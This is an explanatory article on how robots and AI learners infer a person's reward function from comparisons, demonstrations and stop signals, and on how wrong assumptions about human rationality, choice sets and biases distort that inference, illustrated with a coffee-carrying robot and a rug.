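# Wrong models of human behaviour when a machine learns goals from several kinds of feedback

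## How can a machine infer what a person wants from several kinds of feedback?

Reward learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a machine infers what a person wants from what that person does. In the older approach, engineers write the goal in advance as a rule that scores outcomes, and the machine tries to get the highest score. Such rules are hard to get right. If engineers increase the weight on efficiency to smooth a robot arm's motion in one room, the arm may pass too close to somebody in another room. So around 2000, researchers began building systems that infer the rule instead. Early systems learned from watching a person perform the task. Later ones also learned from asking people which of two attempts they preferred, and from people pushing the robot's arm aside or switching the robot off.

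Each of these kinds of feedback is a channel, and the AI system or robot that receives it is the learner. No channel shows the person's wishes directly, so the learner has to infer them. To infer what the person wants from a push on the arm, for example, it needs an assumption about how people with different wishes would push, called the human model. Much of the difficulty in reward learning arises because human models are never quite right.

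### A robot, a mug and a rug

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) simulates a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee past a laptop and a person. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows a small grid with a rug in it. An example that combines the two is a household robot that must carry a mug from the kitchen to a desk, with a rug in between. The robot can roll straight across the rug or take a longer way round, but it doesn't know whether the person minds marks on the rug.

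A trajectory is everything the robot does from start to finish, which in this example is its route. A reward function, written r, gives each trajectory a score that represents how much the person wants it. Researchers often build the score as a weighted sum of features. Suppose that delivering the coffee adds 1.5 points and taking the detour subtracts 1 point. There are then two candidate reward functions: marks on the rug subtract 2 points if the person is careful about the rug, and nothing if the person only wants the coffee quickly.

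| What the robot does | Score if the person is careful | Score if the person wants speed |
|---|---|---|
| Goes round the rug | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Goes straight across | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Stops before the rug | 0 | 0 |

Real problems have many more candidate reward functions. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) uses grids of coloured squares, where the reward depends on the colours the robot crosses. It uses 1,000 candidates, spread over the range of possible reward functions.

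The learner starts with a prior, a probability for each candidate before any feedback arrives. Say it is 50% each. When feedback c comes in, the learner asks of every candidate how probable that feedback would be if this were what the person wanted. The answer is the likelihood, P(c | r). Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the learner's probabilities after the feedback:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) × P(r)

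The sign ∝ means "in proportion to"; the learner rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With a 50–50 prior, going round and going across both have an average score of 0.5, so the robot has no reason to prefer either. One piece of feedback is enough to give it a preference. Which route it then prefers, and how strongly, depends on the likelihood, which comes from the human model.

### Reward-rational choice

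For years, researchers modelled each kind of feedback with its own mathematics. Jeon and colleagues showed that a single scheme, which they call reward-rational choice, covers most kinds. It treats a person giving feedback as choosing from a set of options, and choosing fairly well according to the reward function.

The scheme needs a choice set C and a grounding function ψ. The choice set contains the options from which the person chose. Sometimes these are explicit, as when the person is asked to pick the better of two videos, but often they are implicit and the learner has to guess them. The grounding function turns each option into robot behaviour. The learner needs it because a reward function scores trajectories, and much feedback isn't a trajectory. For example, ψ maps the sentence "avoid the rug" to all the routes that stay off the rug, and the learner averages their scores.

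The same method applies to behaviour that nobody meant as feedback. Jeon and colleagues give the example of shoes in a neat row by the front door. Somebody made the effort to line them up when they could have left the hallway in many other states, so a robot can learn that it shouldn't scatter them.

What remains is to say how well people choose. The scheme uses the Boltzmann formula:

P(c | r, β) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

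Here r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that option c leads to, and the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set. The exponential turns each score into a positive weight, and each option's probability is its share of the total weight. β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the person chooses uniformly at random. As β grows, the person becomes more likely to choose the best option, and in the limit always does.

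If the rewards of two options differ by 1, a person with β = 1 picks the better one with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), about 73%. At β = 0.1 the probability is 52%, close to chance, and at β = 5 it is above 99%. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding ten points to every option's reward changes nothing. Because β multiplies the reward, doubling β and halving every reward also leaves the person's behaviour unchanged. A value of β can therefore be interpreted only once the scale of the rewards is fixed.

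One derivation of the Boltzmann formula comes from discrete choice theory, which economists used to study how people choose their transport. As *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) explains, the person perceives each option's reward plus a random error and picks whichever looks best. If the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the Boltzmann formula gives the probability of each choice. Jeon and colleagues instead suppose that a person settles for good enough and falls short of the best available reward by some amount ε on average. Of all the patterns of choice that fit this description, the Boltzmann formula is the most random, so it adds no further assumption about the person. A larger ε means a smaller β. This is a decent reason to use the formula when you know nothing else about somebody, but it is not evidence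 that people behave that way.

### A comparison, a demonstration and a stop

In a comparison the choice set is the pair of trajectories on the screen, ξ₁ and ξ₂, and grounding is trivial because the options are trajectories already:

P(ξ₁ | r, β) = exp(β r(ξ₁)) / [exp(β r(ξ₁)) + exp(β r(ξ₂))]

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose the robot shows its owner both routes and the owner picks the one round the rug. With β = 1, a careful owner makes this choice 73% of the time. An owner in a hurry, for whom the route across is better by 1 point, makes it by mistake 27% of the time. Since the prior was even, the posterior is 73% for "careful", and the robot now goes round. It has learned nothing about whether the owner wants coffee, because both routes deliver it.

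In a demonstration the person performs the task, for instance by steering the robot to the desk. The choice set is now Ξ, every trajectory the person could have performed. Nobody lists them. The learner has to assume them:

P(ξ | r, β) = exp(β r(ξ)) / Σ exp(β r(ξ′)), summed over all ξ′ in Ξ

If the three rows of the table were the only possibilities, a careful owner would demonstrate the way round with probability 51% and a hurried one with probability 23%. This is slightly weaker evidence about the rug than the comparison, with odds of 2.2 to 1 instead of 2.7 to 1. But the owner could also have stopped short and didn't, so the demonstration is evidence about the coffee as well. Jeon and colleagues find the same in their grid, where a demonstration establishes that the goal is good but a comparison between two routes that both reach the goal doesn't reveal its value.

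Many papers use a variant in which the person chooses one action at a time. In each state s, the person takes action a with probability proportional to exp(β Q(s, a)), where Q is the expected total reward from taking that action and acting well afterwards. The likelihood of the whole demonstration is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Ghosal and colleagues prefer this version because nobody can choose an entire route beforehand on a slippery floor.

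A stop signal looks like very thin evidence. The person presses the button and that is all. Its choice set has two members, pressing the button and leaving it alone. Leaving it alone grounds to the trajectory ξ that the robot was about to complete. Pressing it at time t grounds to ξ up to that moment followed by standing still for the rest of the time; call this ξ_halt. Then

P(off | r, β) = exp(β r(ξ_halt)) / [exp(β r(ξ_halt)) + exp(β r(ξ))]

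Suppose the robot heads for the rug and the owner stops it just short. For a careful owner, halting scores 0 and carrying on scores −0.5, so the probability of a stop is 62%. For an owner in a hurry, carrying on scores 1.5, so the probability is only 18%. The stop therefore gives odds of 3.4 to 1 that the owner is careful, which is the strongest evidence of the three.

These numbers depend on how the designer interprets a button press, and designers differ. Ghosal and colleagues assume the person sees the robot's whole planned route and picks the best moment to end it, so the choice set contains every possible stopping time. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) models a supervisor whose patience wears out. At each step the chance of a stop is 1 − exp(−λ × D), where D adds up how far the robot's actions have fallen short of the best ones, giving older mistakes less weight, and λ measures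 how unforgiving the supervisor is. Under this model a stop late in a route can be a response to earlier mistakes, while in the two-option model it reflects only what was about to happen, so the same press leads to different conclusions about the reward.

### Several channels at once

Combining several kinds of feedback is useful because each kind alone leaves some uncertainty about what the person wants. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, measured how many reward functions remain possible in a small grid after feedback from a teacher who never errs. After five pieces of feedback, demonstrations had ruled out the most. With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out more than demonstrations, since they can rank any trajectory against any other while demonstrations show only the best ones. Stop signals ruled out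 the least in both cases. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, give further reasons to combine them: data from one source may correct a bias in another, people can use whichever kind suits them or the task, and the learner can ask for the kind it needs most. On one grid, Baur and colleagues combined simulated comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops and reached 95 on a scale where 100 is a robot trained on the true reward and 0 is random behaviour; the best single kind reached 78. Part of this gain came from having more data. When they held the total amount of feedback fixed, one well-chosen kind often beat the mixture on the small grids, although mixtures did about as well or better on the harder control tasks.

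Developers already combine several kinds of feedback when they train large language models. They typically start with demonstrations, which are answers written by experts, and train the model to imitate them. They then collect comparisons between answers, fit a reward function to those comparisons, and train the model to score well on it. Zeng and colleagues give two reasons for using both: good written answers are more expensive than comparisons, and a model that only imitates them does worse than one that also looks for answers people like better. Because the two kinds of feedback are used in sequence, the reward function is learned from the comparisons alone.

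Fusion in the stricter sense infers one reward function from all the channels together, and the standard way to do it is to multiply. If the person has given feedback c₁ to cₙ, each with its own choice set Cᵢ and its own coefficient βᵢ, then

P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = Π exp(βᵢ r(cᵢ)) / Σ exp(βᵢ r(c′)), each sum over c′ in Cᵢ

where Π stands for the product over all n pieces. For the coffee robot that means multiplying odds. The comparison gave 2.7 to 1 for "careful", the demonstration 2.2 and the stop 3.4. Together that makes about 20 to 1, a posterior of 95%, although no single piece of feedback took the learner past 77%.

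The product rule combines channels such as demonstrations and comparisons without the hand-tuned weights that older methods use to add up a separate penalty for each channel. Baur and colleagues rightly emphasise this advantage, but the coefficients still act as weights. A channel with a high βᵢ changes the posterior a lot and one with a low βᵢ barely changes it, so choosing the coefficients means deciding how much to trust each channel.

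The rule also assumes that the different pieces of feedback are conditionally independent given the reward. Once you know what the owner wants, learning how they answered the comparison must not help you predict whether they will press the stop button. Jeon and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable when the learner asks for one kind of feedback at a time, but point out that it fails when people can choose which kind to give.

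There are ways to do without it. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, combine a driver's tug on the steering wheel with what the driver says. A tug away from some traffic cones might express a dislike of cones or a wish to change lanes, and "stay away!" doesn't say from what. Their likelihood for the words therefore depends on the tug as well as on the reward:

P(tug, words | r) = P(tug | r) × P(words | tug, r)

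That is true of any two events without further assumptions. Using it requires a model of how people talk about what their hands are doing, and Abi Nader and colleagues use a language model for this. In simulated driving and robot manipulation, their method cut the error in the learned reward by more than 70% compared with learning from the physical corrections alone, and by a similar margin compared with a cruder way of combining the corrections with the words.

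### Where the human model can be wrong

Misspecification is a mismatch between the human model and how the person behaves. It can occur in three obvious places in the Boltzmann formula.

The number β can be wrong. Most systems don't measure it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the standard practice as one fixed β for the overall noisiness of human feedback, and Ghosal and colleagues observe that many papers leave β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1. Imagine that the coffee robot's owner answers comparisons while on the phone, with a true β of 0.1, and the learner assumes 5. The answer "round the rug" deserves odds of 1.1 to 1. The learner gives it 148 to 1. (An error in the other direction tends to do less harm, as Ghosal and colleagues found.)

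The learner can also be wrong about the choice set, the options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy wrapping because they didn't notice the cheaper, bigger packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both concludes that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts. The coffee robot makes the same mistake if a chair blocked the way round the rug during the demonstration and the robot doesn't know it. Its owner drove it across the rug because there was no better route, but the robot infers that the rug doesn't matter. Comparisons mostly avoid this error because both options are on the screen. Demonstrations are vulnerable to it, and the error enters their formula through the sum over Ξ.

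Lastly, the formula assumes that people act for the reward itself, but someone who knows that a robot is watching may act to teach it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call the first kind of behaviour literal and the second pedagogic. In their example, a robot knows that walking on pavement is fine and is learning whether walking on grass is too. If it is, a literal person walks on each half the time, while a pedagogic person chooses the grass to show that it is allowed.

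Now the robot sees somebody keep to the pavement. If it reads this literally, starts with an even prior and assumes the person makes no mistakes, the odds are 2 to 1 that grass is forbidden. If it assumes the person is teaching, the same behaviour is close to proof, because a teacher allowed to use the grass would have used it. Milli and Dragan's pedagogic person gives demonstration d with a probability proportional to P(r | d), the belief in the true reward r that d would produce in a learner who reads people literally. This model of the person therefore includes the person's own model of the learner, so more of it can be wrong.

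### Measuring the damage

Two quantities recur in the experiments. Entropy measures how spread out the posterior is:

H = −Σ P(r) log₂ P(r)

Entropy is highest when all candidates are equally likely and falls to zero when the learner is certain of one. The coffee robot's entropy starts at 1 bit, drops to 0.84 with the comparison, and drops to 0.27 with all three pieces of feedback. Low entropy means the learner is confident, which is good only if the confidence is justified. To check this, Freedman and colleagues compute the posterior twice, once with the person's real choice set and once with the wrong one, and subtract the second entropy from the first. A positive difference means the error made the learner overconfident, and a negative difference means it made the learner underconfident.

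Regret is the true reward the person loses because the robot acted on the reward function it inferred. If the owner is in a hurry and the robot goes round, regret is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 point. Papers measure regret against different baselines. Ghosal and colleagues compare the robot with one that knows the true reward function. Freedman and colleagues compare it with one that saw the same feedback and interpreted it using the correct human model. With the second baseline, regret can be negative, since a wrong model sometimes leads the robot to the better action by luck.

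The two baselines can disagree about a single case. Suppose the hurried owner, whose β really is 1, picks "round the rug" by mistake. A learner with the right β goes round, and so does a learner that assumes β = 5, so each has a regret of 1 against the true reward function. On the measure of Freedman and colleagues, the wrong β adds no regret, because the right one would have led to the same route. The learners' entropies do differ, at 0.84 bits for the first and 0.06 for the second, and this difference matters once more feedback arrives. Suppose the owner later demonstrates the route straight across, and both learners read this demonstration with the right β of 1. It gives odds of 3.4 to 1 for "in a hurry", which outweighs the first learner's 2.7 to 1 for "careful", so its robot now goes across. The second learner had odds of 148 to 1 for "careful" and still has 44 to 1, so its robot keeps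 going round.

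## What happens when the machine assumes people make fewer mistakes than they do?

The learner that kept the coffee robot going round the rug had assumed β = 5 for an owner whose real β was 1. If it had assumed β = 0.2, it would have given the mistaken answer little weight, and the demonstration that followed would have sent the robot straight across. Ghosal and colleagues also found in simulation that a learner does badly when it overestimates β but loses little when it underestimates it. They offer three propositions to explain why. These are too strong as stated, but a corrected version explains the result well.

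### Why mistakes weigh more than correct answers

Ghosal and colleagues state that if the person never errs, the true reward function is always a best fit, meaning that no other candidate makes the feedback more probable, whatever finite β the learner assumes. Their proof compares only the numerators of the Boltzmann formula and leaves out the sum in the denominator, and the claim can fail when that sum is included. For example, two candidates might both score the chosen option above the alternative, the true one by 0.1 points and the other by 4. At β = 1, the true candidate gives the choice a probability of 52% and the other gives it 98%, so the wrong candidate fits better. A weaker claim does hold: when the person picks the best option, the probability of that pick under the true reward function starts at chance for β = 0 and never falls as β grows.

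The next proposition is that the learner becomes more confident as its assumed β rises, but the proof covers only the two extremes. At β = 0, every option is equally likely under every candidate, so the learner gains no information from the feedback. As β goes to infinity, the learner rules out every candidate under which the person's choice wasn't the best. In between, confidence can rise and then fall. With the 4-point and 0.1-point candidates and an even prior, the posterior is 50/50 at β = 0, about 65/35 at β = 1, and about 58/42 at β = 10. It returns to 50/50 at very high β because a person who never errs would pick the same option under either candidate.

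Confidence rises steadily with β when two candidate reward functions disagree about which of two options is better. If the first favours the chosen option by a points and the second favours the alternative by b points, the odds in favour of the first are (1 + exp(βb)) / (1 + exp(−βa)), which grow without limit as β increases. Mistakes produce this kind of disagreement, because the true reward function ranks a mistaken choice below another option.

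The last proposition deals with mistakes directly. Call the person's choice c, the best option c\*, and the true reward function r\*. Let Δ be the reward the person gave up, r\*(c\*) − r\*(c). The sum in the Boltzmann formula includes a term for c\*, and dropping all the other terms can only make the fraction larger:

P(c | r\*, β) ≤ exp(β r\*(c)) / exp(β r\*(c\*)) = exp(−βΔ)

For the hurried owner who picks the way round by mistake, Δ is 1. The ceiling on the likelihood is 37% at β = 1, 0.7% at β = 5 and 0.005% at β = 10. (Only the ceiling has to fall exponentially. With more than two options the likelihood itself can rise at first, if the person picked something better than average.)

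A correct answer often can't repair this damage. Suppose the hurried owner makes that one mistake, and the robot then offers the full detour beside a route that clips the edge of the rug, leaving half the marks and needing no detour. Someone in a hurry prefers the clipped route by 1 point. A careful owner would give both routes 0.5 points and pick either half the time. So however reliable the learner thinks the owner is, choosing the clipped route is at most twice as probable for a hurried owner as for a careful one. The evidence from the mistake has no such limit:

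| Assumed β | Odds for "careful" from the mistake | Odds for "in a hurry" from each correct answer | Correct answers needed to outweigh the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 to 1 | 1.05 to 1 | 3 |
| 1 (true value) | 2.7 to 1 | 1.46 to 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 1.99 to 1 | 8 |
| 10 | 22,026 to 1 | 2.00 to 1 | 15 |

When β is ten times too low, the learner is less sure but still favours the right conclusion after the same three answers. It needs fifteen answers when β is ten times too high, which means it assumes people make fewer mistakes than they do.

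### What happens in simulation, and with unlimited data

Ghosal and colleagues tested this on their coloured grid, where moves don't always go as intended. Each of the 1,000 candidate reward functions is a unit vector with one value for each of the four colours. Each learner received five pieces of feedback, all of one kind, from simulated people who followed the Boltzmann formula, and the robot then acted on the average of the posterior. One learner always assumed β = 1, another knew the true β, and a third used an estimate made beforehand. Regret was scaled so that a robot acting on the true reward function scored 0 and a robot moving at random scored 1.

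For demonstrations, comparisons and stop signals, when people were much noisier than β = 1, the learner with the default value had clearly higher regret than the other two, which did about equally well. When people were more reliable than β = 1, so that the default was an underestimate, its regret stayed close to the others'. Underestimation did increase the squared difference between the inferred and true colour values. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to reward functions that differ by a constant but lead to the same behaviour. Averaging probably contributes too, because an unsure learner averages many vectors that point in different directions, which gives a short vector that can still rank the colours correctly.

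More recently, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) found similar results in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They simulated demonstrators at four values of β, ranging from random to optimal behaviour, and paired each one with learners assuming each of the four values. They then measured how much probability the learner gave to the best action. With few demonstrations, learners did best when they assumed the demonstrator was less reliable than it was. Overall, slightly underestimating β worked better than overestimating it. This doesn't hold for large underestimates, since a learner that assumes β = 0 learns nothing.

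Both experiments gave the learner little data. With unlimited data from one channel, a wrong β alone does no harm. Because β only scales the reward, a learner that assumes β = 5 when the true value is 1 can fit the behaviour perfectly with a reward function one-fifth the size, which keeps all the routes in the same order. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved more generally in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, whatever β the learner assumes, it ends up ranking all possible ways of behaving in the same order as the true reward function does.

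*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that a rescaled reward function can account for the extra mistakes only if it is small enough to be among the learner's candidates. In the coloured grid, every candidate has length 1, so no rescaled version is available and the learner has to account for the extra mistakes with different colour values. Fusion adds another difficulty, because two channels may need different rescalings and a single reward function can supply only one.

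### How much harm can a small error do?

People also depart from the Boltzmann formula in ways that no value of β describes. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a nearly correct human model guarantees a nearly correct reward function. Their learner picks the single best-fitting reward function instead of keeping a posterior. They measure the reward error as the squared distance between the inferred parameters θ̃ and the true ones θ\*, and the error in the human model as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence is the average, over the actions the person takes, of the logarithm of the ratio of each action's true probability to its assumed probability. It is zero when the two agree.

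Hong and colleagues first show that a small error in the model of a person can cause a large error in what the learner infers. Imagine a person who picks a number between 0 and 1. High numbers are good if a parameter θ is near 1, and low numbers are good if θ is near 0. The person follows the Boltzmann formula, except that when θ is almost 0, they greatly overrate a tiny interval around the number 1. The interval is so narrow that the overrating barely changes their behaviour overall, and the divergence from the formula can be made as small as you like. But if the learner's data consists of one choice, and that choice is 1, it infers that θ is near 1 when it is near 0. Hong and colleagues prove that a similar bias exists for any dataset in any environment with continuous actions, with an error of more than half the largest possible squared distance. They also note that such a bias is contrived,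 because it has to affect exactly the actions that appear in the data.

Their second result rules out such disasters under certain conditions:

average of ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2 / c) × KL divergence

The average is over the datasets the person might produce, and the divergence is averaged over the situations the person meets. One condition is that, under the correct human model, exactly one reward function fits the data best. The other is that both the real behaviour and the human model are strongly log-concave. This means that the logarithm of any action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, bends downwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c.

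With plenty of data, the inferred reward function fits at least as well as the true one does under the same human model. No model can fit better, on average, than the person's real behaviour, so this advantage is at most the KL divergence between that behaviour and the model's predictions under the true reward. If the curve of fit against reward parameters bends sharply enough, any point that fits almost as well as the peak must lie close to it. The bound on the squared distance between the inferred and true rewards is proportional to the divergence, so halving the guaranteed distance requires cutting the divergence to a quarter.

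Log-concavity is hard to satisfy. It fails when an action goes from good to bad and back to good as a parameter increases. Hong and colleagues give an example on a 3 × 3 grid, where moving up is best when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. Ordinary comparisons also fail the condition once the reward has several weights. If two routes differ only in the marks they leave on the rug, the owner's answer is equally probable whatever the coffee is worth, so the curve is flat as the weight on coffee changes.

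In the experiments, better human models led to better reward functions. Hong and colleagues simulated people on three small grids who underestimated how often moves go astray, or who cared too little about later rewards. They also simulated pilots in Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad, who misjudged their engines or hadn't finished learning. In each case, the reward error grew smoothly and less than proportionally as the learner's human model diverged from the simulated person's behaviour. They then collected landings from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They used a program trained to imitate these people as a stand-in for the real human policy. The reward error fell as the learner's human model moved from near-perfect piloting towards this policy.

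These results are encouraging, but they come from easy tasks with only one unknown number each, the value of the goal or the position of the pad. Skalse and Abate (2024) also criticise the theory in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They note that several reward functions usually fit the data equally well, and that nobody has established when log-concavity holds. Squared distance is also a poor measure of harm. Multiplying a reward function by 100 moves it far from the original without changing what the robot should do, while a tiny reward function and its negative are close together but rank everything in opposite orders.

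They measure how differently two reward functions rank behaviour, and on this measure even a tiny error can be serious. Their example uses the discount factor γ, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of waiting. Suppose a person can go from the hall to the desk directly or through the kitchen. Take any reward function, add γ₁ × x for entering the kitchen and subtract x for leaving it. For someone with discount factor γ₁, the later loss cancels the earlier gain, so their behaviour stays the same. For someone with discount factor γ₂, the value of the kitchen route changes by (γ₁ − γ₂) × x. If γ₁ is 0.99, γ₂ is 0.98 and x is 100, the change is 1 point, which could reverse the choice. A learner that assumes γ₁ can't tell the two reward functions apart, although the better route may differ between them when the discount factor is really γ₂.

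This is a worst case over all conceivable reward functions, and it requires an odd one that gives a large reward for entering the kitchen and a large penalty for leaving. The problem would never arise for a learner that considers only a few plausible candidates. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the candidates may avoid the problem, as long as the true reward function remains among them. Such a restriction is probably why the experiments of Hong and colleagues went so well.

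### Short-sighted people read as careless ones

A large bias can badly mislead the learner even when there are few candidate reward functions. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases, including short-sightedness, and a learner that assumed they were all Boltzmann choosers with β = 10. They scored the learner by the probability its posterior gave to the true reward function. Sometimes it scored worse than if it had ignored the person and kept its prior.

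One example is a 5 × 5 grid of slippery ice. Falling into a hole loses 10 points, and two squares hold rewards worth between 0 and 4. A person who plans at most four steps ahead starts near the bottom reward. The top reward is out of range, so they walk to the bottom one. The learner assumes the person is a Boltzmann chooser, who would do this only if the bottom reward were not much smaller than the top one, so it infers that this is the case.

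Suppose the top reward is really worth 4 and the bottom one 1, and treat the walk as a single choice between them, ignoring the ice and the delay. At β = 10, the learner gives the person's choice of the bottom reward a probability of about one in ten trillion under the true reward function, but one half under a candidate that makes both rewards worth 4. At β = 0.1, these probabilities are 43% and 50%, so one walk is only weak evidence against the true reward function. But the short-sighted person makes the same choice every time, and after 20 walks the odds against the true reward function reach 25 to 1. A low β only delays the wrong conclusion, because this mistake repeats, while random mistakes tend to cancel out as feedback accumulates.

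Lowering β, which means assuming people make more mistakes, slows the machine's learning, and this still helps when feedback is scarce. With short-sighted demonstrations on the coloured grid, Ghosal and colleagues found that assuming β = 0.5 brought the learner closer to one with a correct model of the bias, while assuming β = 5 took it further away. But lowering β for all feedback also makes the machine learn less from good feedback. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* therefore lowers it only for comparisons where a language model judges that the chosen answer reflects a bias.

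Chan and colleagues recommend modelling the bias itself, and they find that a rough model is often enough. A learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength usually did better than one that assumed Boltzmann choice. So did a learner that assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness, for example that the person heavily discounts later rewards when they actually stop planning after a fixed number of steps.

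A biased person can reveal more about their goals than a rational one if the learner models the bias correctly. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers merging into a lane under four possible reward functions, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so watching them left the probability of the true reward function near its prior of 25%. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake when they cared a lot about speed, and merged normally otherwise. A learner that knew how far ahead these drivers planned typically gave the true reward function a probability of about 50%.

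## What happens when the machine is wrong about which options the person had?

A person can choose perfectly among their options and still mislead a learner that assumes they had others. In the peanut example from Freedman and colleagues, a correct β doesn't prevent this. If the shopper always buys the best packet they notice, a learner that correctly assumes they choose without mistakes becomes certain that they prefer the expensive, flashy packet to the cheaper one they overlooked.

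People often seem to overlook options. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, studied more than 100,000 American households that chose a car insurance deductible, the part of a repair bill they pay themselves. The choices suggest strong risk aversion if every household considered every deductible on offer, but they are compatible with much weaker risk aversion if households considered only some of them. In the version published in 2021, more than three in four households made choices that the model could explain only if they had not considered every deductible.

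### Five kinds of wrong choice set

Freedman and colleagues sort the errors by how the learner's assumed choice set overlaps with the real one, and by whether the person had the best option in the two sets combined.

| Class | The learner's assumed choice set | Did the person have the best option? | Mean regret | Usual effect on the learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves out real options | Yes | 0.04 | Overconfident |
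| A2 | Adds options the person lacked | Yes | −0.04 | Underconfident |
| A3 | Does both | Yes | −0.001 | Overconfident |
| B2 | Adds options the person lacked | No | 0.23 | Underconfident |
| B3 | Does both | No | 2.06 | No clear tendency |

There is no B1, because a learner that adds no options can't include a better one than the person had. The scheme also excludes cases where the person does something outside the learner's choice set. Such an action shows that the choice set is wrong, so the learner can fall back on some safe behaviour. A poor fit to the person's behaviour can be another warning sign. In a simulated driving scenario from *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), even the best-fitting combination of reward function, β and discount factor failed to capture the behaviour of a driver with limited attention.

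The numbers in the table come from four grids of 20 × 20 squares, with varying amounts of lava and a goal in the bottom right corner. The learner was given the reward for reaching the goal, 2 points, but had to infer how much the person minded lava and each step taken. For each grid, Freedman and colleagues listed every route that is best under at least one candidate reward function, and drew the real and assumed choice sets at random from that list. They did this six times per class on each grid, for 24 cases per class. The simulated person always demonstrated the best route in the real set. The learner inferred the reward function from this demonstration using the Boltzmann formula and the assumed set, and the robot acted on the average of the posterior. Regret is measured against a robot that was given the real choice set.

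Median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong choice set usually did no harm. The harm was concentrated in B3, where the worst case had a regret of 24.7, compared with 1.6 in B2 and 1.2 in A3. That case accounts for half of the B3 average. Without it, the average would still be about 1.1, well above the other classes. However, 24 cases are too few to say how often regret this high occurs.

### How a demonstration can count against the truth

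In one B3 example, the person can manage only two routes, both long and full of lava. They dislike lava and delay, so they demonstrate the route with slightly less lava. The learner wrongly assumes they could have taken other routes that are shorter and have less lava, and it leaves out the route they rejected. Of the routes the learner considers, the demonstrated one is the longest and has the most lava, so it is the worst choice under any reward function that penalises both lava and delay, and the best under any that rewards both. The learner therefore infers that the person wants lava and delay.

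The chair that blocks the way round the rug can lead the coffee robot to the same mistake. Suppose the owner considers only two ways of getting the coffee to the desk: straight across the rug, or in a zigzag that leaves twice the marks. A careful owner scores these −0.5 and −2.5, while an owner in a hurry scores both 1.5. The owner is careful and drives straight across. With β = 1, this is what the learner concludes:

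| Assumed choice set | Probability of "straight across" if careful | Probability if in a hurry | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, zigzag (the real set) | 88% | 50% | 1.8 to 1 for "careful" |
| Straight, round, stop (B3) | 19% | 63% | 3.4 to 1 for "in a hurry" |
| Straight, zigzag, round, stop (B2) | 18% | 39% | 2.1 to 1 for "in a hurry" |

Adding the zigzag to the learner's set of options weakens the wrong conclusion, because the learner now takes into account that the owner avoided something worse. The conclusion is still wrong, because the learner still treats the way round as an option the owner turned down.

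Freedman and colleagues say that a person's choice can be the worst option in the assumed set only in B3. Their argument works only if the person had at least two options, because a set containing all of them then also contains one the person rejected. But the shopper in their own example noticed only one packet. The learner's assumed set contains that packet and a better one. This is B2, because nothing is left out, yet the purchase is the worse of the two, so the learner infers the reverse of the shopper's preference.

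They also tried a more lifelike error on a fifth grid. Here the simulated person considered only routes that end at the goal, as most people would when asked to show how to reach it. The learner treated the goal as one feature among several, so the routes it assumed the person had considered also included one that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. Under the true reward function, this route was better than the one the person showed, which was long and crossed lava. Including this one extra route was enough to produce a regret of 0.67, even though the learner was less confident than it would have been with the right choice set (the entropy of its posterior was 0.61 higher).

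### When the errors average out

Freedman and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a wrong choice set does no harm on average. Take two choice sets, X and Y, and suppose the person would give the same feedback c from either. Let R(X, c) be the true reward the robot earns when the learner reads c with choice set X. Then:

- if the real set is X and the learner assumes Y, regret is R(X, c) − R(Y, c);
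- if the real set is Y and the learner assumes X, regret is R(Y, c) − R(X, c).

These add up to zero, so the expected regret is zero if the two situations are equally likely. Swapping the real and assumed sets turns one class into the other, which is also why the rows for A1 and A2 mirror each other.

The proof assumes almost nothing about the learner. It would hold even for a bad method of interpreting feedback, because it only compares how the method performs with the wrong choice set to how it performs with the right one. A robot can therefore have an expected regret of zero and still perform badly.

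The theorem depends almost entirely on its symmetry assumptions, which are unrealistic. Designers don't assume too many options and too few equally often. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) points out that the standard practice is to assume the person could have demonstrated anything the robot is physically able to do, which is always too much. The other condition, that the person would give the same feedback from either set, fails whenever the person lacks the best option. For example, the shopper would have bought the cheaper packet if they had seen it. So the theorem doesn't apply to B2 or B3, where most of the regret arises.

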